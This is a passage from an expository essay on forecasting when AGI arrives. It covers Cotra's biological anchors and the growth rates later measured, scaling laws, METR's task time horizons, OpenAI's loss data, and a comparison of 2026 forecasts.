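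For these reasons he did not treat the model's median as the most likely date. He contrasted it with a climate model, which includes every major factor that could change the temperature, whereas Cotra's model omits some factors that are almost certain to matter. He used it to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend:

| Transformative AI by | What the model suggests developers could afford | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
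|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Enough training compute in some plausible scenarios | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | Training models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computing to attempt even once | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | As much computing as all animals in history have done | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

This defense works well against the argument that the anchors are too high. If Yudkowsky is right that researchers will find a method that needs less computing, AGI will come sooner than the anchors suggest, and they can still serve as a rough latest date. But AGI could come later than that date if something other than computing is the bottleneck, which is why Karnofsky's probability for 2100 was only two in three.

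The model is much less useful for setting an earliest date. It estimates how much computing would probably be enough, but less might also work, so it gives little reason to rule out a high probability for 2036. Karnofsky had other reasons for caution, such as the time needed to assemble training data. His view of what developers could afford by 2036 also depended on Cotra's growth rates, which turned out to be too low.

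### How the growth rates turned out

In February 2026, Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's median no longer seemed plausible to him. He said current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect present methods to fail. Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 in 2022.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander does not think this change explains the error in the original forecast, since AI has barely begun to speed up its own development in the way Davidson modeled.

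He found a better explanation in John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Crox used measurements from 2020 to 2025, which the earlier forecasters did not have, along with AI companies' plans for the next few years. He found that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox found that training compute alone was, by coincidence, also growing 3.6-fold a year, through higher spending, cheaper computing and longer training runs. Algorithms were improving threefold a year on top of that, so effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year.

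Alexander puts the gap in Cotra's model at twelve orders of magnitude, roughly from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. The table shows how long it takes to close that gap at constant growth rates, and how correcting only one of the two inputs would have changed that time. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, so their total implies that they expected training compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

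| Growth rates used | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only training compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Found by Crox | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

Starting from 2020, the forecast is 2042 at the expected growth rates and 2032 at the rates Crox found. When Crox put those rates into Davidson's full model, it gave 2030. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. This supports Alexander's view that correcting the estimate for algorithms alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones.

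Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own median was about ten years later than the 2042 date implied by constant growth. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply that effective compute grows only about 2.4-fold a year. If it grows 3.6-fold a year for five years and 2.4-fold a year after that, it increases by twelve orders of magnitude in about 29 years, reaching that level in 2049.

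The faster rate may not last either. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it will be nearly 5 million times larger after twelve years. If computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, cheaper hardware will provide a factor of less than 60, and developers will have to supply the remaining factor of about 80,000 by spending more and training for longer. If they relied on spending alone, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost about $400 billion in 2032.

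Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computing it took to train a network to match AlexNet, the program that started the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less computing, a halving about every 16 months.

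She then assumed progress would be slower than the measured rate. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet aim directly at lowering the cost of training a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Using the measured rate unadjusted would have improved the forecast only modestly. A halving every 16 months is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and with her other assumptions the twelve orders of magnitude would still have taken 18 years.

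The larger problem was the benchmark, which was matching AlexNet. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. The most advanced AI models were doing much harder tasks, and their training had more room for improvement.

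Some early readers had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the seemingly complicated model depended on a few numbers, and that Cotra had studied the wrong ones most closely. He mainly objected to her assumption about Moore's Law, but mentioned algorithmic progress in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also criticized her for using single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Using a range for each would have given more weight to early dates and might have shown how much the model's results depended on the two rates.

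### Whether the method failed or only one input

Alexander concludes that the method was mostly sound and that one bad estimate ruined the result. AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centers, as Cotra had expected, and scaling laws mostly held. He thinks her anchors fit both how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have left to go. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

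Alexander's critics reply that a forecast should get credit for being right, and that this one was wrong. They also reject the argument that the errors in its estimates cancel out. Averaging helps when each estimate is a reasonable attempt with its own random errors, but they think the process behind these estimates was unsound. They cite the evolution anchor, which attributes most of evolution's computing to nematodes, as a sign of this. On this view, Cotra was lucky that her average fell near a plausible figure, and Alexander allows that it may have been luck.

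The critics are right about the cancelling. If the forecast is the same with one anchor as with six, the other five added little except a wider range. The argument for the method then depends on that one anchor, which the events of 2020 to 2026 have not tested. Crox measured how fast effective compute was growing. Nobody can measure how much effective compute AGI needs until someone builds it, and how far away AGI "feels" is weak evidence. A forecaster who corrects the growth rates and gets 2030 is still using Cotra's guess about how much compute AGI needs.

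Alexander tries to narrow that guess by ruling out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is how much experience is needed to judge a change during training, which can be much shorter than the tasks a model can do afterwards. Language models that now work for hours got much of their training from predicting the next word, where feedback comes almost at once. That counts in favor of shorter horizons. The median for the short-horizon anchor is 10³² FLOP, nine orders of magnitude above GPT-3. At the rate Crox found, effective compute would grow by that much in about nine years.

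Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected AGI well before 2050 because researchers would either succeed with existing methods or look for better ones, and Alexander grants that this reasoning has held up well. But Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The closest candidate appeared in 2024, when developers began training models to do much more computing before they answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm, but some of his critics think it is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it lets a model improve without a larger training run. The change weakens any forecast based on training compute alone, though developers still train these models by the same basic method of adjusting weights.

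The main error in Cotra's forecast therefore came from its estimate of how quickly engineers learn to train models with less compute, not from its estimate of the brain. This rate is the second of Yudkowsky's three factors, and better measurements of AI could have improved the estimate. The brain estimate could still be badly wrong. But an error of a factor of 100 in the brain's speed, which changes the compute needed for training by a factor of up to 10,000, shifts the date by about seven years at the growth Cotra expected and about four at the rate Crox found.

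## Forecasts from the performance of AI systems

Some forecasters measure how well AI systems perform, work out how fast the scores are improving, and extend the trend to a score that they think amounts to AGI. The measurement premise, as worded, does not apply to these forecasts, because none of their inputs is a fact about the brain. But somebody still has to decide what score counts as general intelligence.

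### Predicting a larger model's error

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and published this formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since nobody can always guess what a writer will put next. The researchers fitted the constants to their results and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

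The researchers' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so Chinchilla required about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. This halves the avoidable error, which is the part of the loss above 1.69, and the next hundredfold increase in computing halves it again.

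Forecasters can use this formula without a theory of intelligence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But the formula predicts only loss, not whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can run a laboratory.

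In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to connect the two with the Direct Approach. If nobody could tell a model's scientific papers from a researcher's, the model could do at least that part of the researcher's job. So they asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model from a person, and how much training the model would need before that amount reached the length of a paper.

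The difference L − E measures how far the model's predictions fall short of perfect ones. It also equals the average evidence that each token of human text gives to an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write any given text. The evidence adds up from token to token. If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, then

tokens needed = s × ln(100) / (L − E)

where s is 1 for an ideal judge and larger for a human one, who misses most of the evidence. An ideal judge could identify Chinchilla after about 19 tokens. The table applies Hoffmann's constants to a text of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper.

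| Text the judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Largest L − E that passes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.00046 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10 times as much | 0.0046 | 10³⁵ |
| 100 times as much | 0.046 | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Barnett and Besiroglu regarded the result as an upper bound, because a model could do useful research without imitating every habit of human writers, and because better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The bound is very loose. A tenfold change in how observant the judge is changes the compute by a factor of about 3 million, and effective compute would take about six years to grow that much even at 10.7-fold a year.

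The bound is also valid only if the formula holds far beyond the models it was fitted to. Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues re-examined Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got different constants, which lower the middle figure in the table by a factor of about 400. With either set of constants, the training run in that row needs far more text than people have ever published. A finished paper also leaves out most of the work behind it, such as the failed experiments.

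### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure closer to ordinary work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives AI agents more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check each result. METR also pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

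Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half. If b is 0.86, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes and 20 percent of the time on tasks that take ten hours.

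The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50 percent chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

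METR published its first results in March 2025. According to a review on emptysqua.re, they showed that the horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion of METR's revised figures, reports that the horizon of recent models was doubling about every three and a half months.

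Even people who study these trends have been surprised. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, which made her forecast look much too cautious.

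But the measurement was already becoming unreliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to show where the model would fail. METR (2026) had expanded the test to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less, and warned that the results depended increasingly on statistical choices. Since May its website has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

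### From a day of work to a month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete half of the tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The number of months to wait is

doubling time × log₂(167 / current horizon)

This takes 3.8 doublings from a horizon of 12 hours. The table starts in February 2026 and uses the estimate for Opus 4.6, along with both ends of its confidence interval.

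| Doubling time | If the horizon was 5.3 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |
| 4.5 months | December 2027 | July 2027 | August 2026 |
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | March 2027 | June 2026 |

Halving the doubling time brings the middle date forward by 13 months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters at least as much. The dates in the last column have already passed, without any measurement that could confirm or refute them. A forecaster who wants an 80 percent success rate has to allow about 2.3 more doublings, or 8 to 16 months.

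Nobody has shown that a month, or any other horizon, is the right target. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses these data to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their predicted dates more than a year earlier, partly because they now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Another reason was that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought such a coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

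That is a judgment about how useful a model seems, and the group later admitted that it was weak. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An Automated Coder would also be only part of an AGI, because programming is only one kind of intellectual work.

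Forecasters who extrapolate from performance do not know what score a general intelligence would get, just as Moravec did not know how much computing a mind takes. Their uncertainty affects the forecast less because the horizon grows so fast. A three-year horizon is only 1.6 doublings longer than a one-year horizon, so Kokotajlo's revision changes the forecast by only about six months. But if no finite horizon is enough, the extrapolation gives no date.

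### The sudden fall in loss

Outsiders had no record of how loss was changing inside the leading companies until November 22, 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so the industry should track how well its models do that. He reports "log-perplexity", another name for loss.

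Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to the data for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss has recently fallen faster, although the scaling law suggests it should slow, because each further reduction takes more computing than the one before. A forecaster who extended the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong within months. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative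 abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

Which rate to use depends on why it changed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing ready for it. If so, the company was catching up, and the fast decline should slow once it has caught up. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the decline could continue or get steeper. The measurement may also be wrong, since OpenAI's test sample is small and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of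 the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss is also only loosely tied to ability. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model is far more capable. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among models anyone can download, capability rose 52 percent as fast for those with the same loss as it did for the best ones overall.

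Broad indexes of AI ability do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a fair criticism of Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI can forecast the loss and has learned roughly which abilities appeared at earlier levels, but it has no formula for predicting which will appear at the next one.

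### Work that a computer can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Developers can reward a model for solving a programming problem much more easily than for choosing a good research direction. Benchmarks are also biased towards verifiable tasks, because the easiest tests to run are those that a program can mark.

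METR's own work supports part of this. METR's *Notes* report that people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new open-ended tasks from the update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

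Whether AI progress seems to be speeding up can depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

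The largest gap comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80 percent success is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its real work, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. The ratios were smaller, 33 and 41, when Naam compared the same models. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

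Naam also lists objections to his comparison, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal when the threshold is an 80 percent success rate. If a fifth of a company's short tasks can't be done because someone described them badly or left out a file, even a perfect model could not score above 80 percent. METR avoids this problem by choosing well-specified tasks, but that makes its tasks easier than ordinary work.

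Forecasters can reply that a gap between two horizons only delays AGI if both horizons are growing. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. If the horizon for open-ended work is a hundred times shorter but doubles just as often, it lags by 6.6 doublings. That is a little over two years if it doubles every four months and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. A constant hundredfold gap would therefore delay the forecast date by only a few years, whereas a gap that keeps widening could put off AGI indefinitely. Kapoor and his co-authors' claim therefore depends on the gap growing, and four months of data from one company is not much evidence that it is.

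Another reply is that AI doesn't have to be good at open-ended work to speed up AI research, much of which is writing code and running experiments. Faster research might then produce better methods for open-ended tasks. Narayanan disputes this in a note on Substack. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people will keep doing the essential work between tasks that is hard to write down. He therefore expects no sudden jump, even if all tasks are automated. He points out that programmers at many companies now write little code themselves, but the companies release software only moderately faster. He accepts that AI may soon overcome its present weaknesses in open-ended research.

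### People as the standard of comparison

These forecasts compare AI with human performance, which can be measured without knowing how the brain produces it. METR, for example, times how long programmers take to complete tasks.

Learning is the hardest case. Some critics say AI will not be general until it can learn from as little data as a child, or keep learning on the job as an employee does. METR acknowledges a version of the second point. It times people who have never seen the project before, so its horizons describe the work of a new hire or an outside contractor. An employee with two years on the project would do the same work much faster. A model that retains nothing between tasks could therefore have a horizon of a month and still be a poor replacement for that employee.

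A researcher could measure this shortfall directly by giving a model and a person the same unfamiliar job for six months and recording how much each improves. If the model improved too slowly, forecasters would need a new trend to extrapolate. They still would not need to know how the brain stores what it learns, although that knowledge might help engineers fix the problem.

Some critics reason from the brain's structure instead. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that today's neural networks cannot become AGI at any size, partly because they can't reorganize themselves as they run. He would have to show that general intelligence needs such reorganization, and for that he would need to know which features of the brain intelligence depends on. Someone who thinks neuroscience has explained little about intelligence is therefore in a poor position to make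 this argument.

### What current forecasts assume

The earliest dates currently forecast come from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI automating its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Later data raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

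New evidence then changed their minds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. She calculated that this would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. Researchers' labor would have to become four to nine times as productive, because they also need computing for experiments, and about ten times as productive after several months in which they had used up the easier ideas.

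Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress more than their scenario had shown for that date. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

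This forecast depends heavily on one report, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers one interpretation, that OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning at different dates. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. A one-time gain would not compound, and the AI Futures forecast depends on gains that do.

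Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler, eight-parameter model, which predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

Broader panels give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a similar date, 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2023 survey's date was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before, and that rewording the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

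| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | AI's effect on research speed is real and compounds |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | A few trends in computing and automation continue |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | It happens this century; each person weighs the evidence separately |
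| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. But the AI Futures group expects the milestones to be close together, because such a system would invent better ways to train itself and quickly learn the remaining jobs. A panel member who accepted AI research without people in 2027 but still said 2050 for all office work would have to believe that those inventions would fail on the open-ended parts of other jobs for more than twenty years. The panel more likely doubted that AI research would happen without people that soon. Its members also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic appeared, and the AI researchers answered three years before it.
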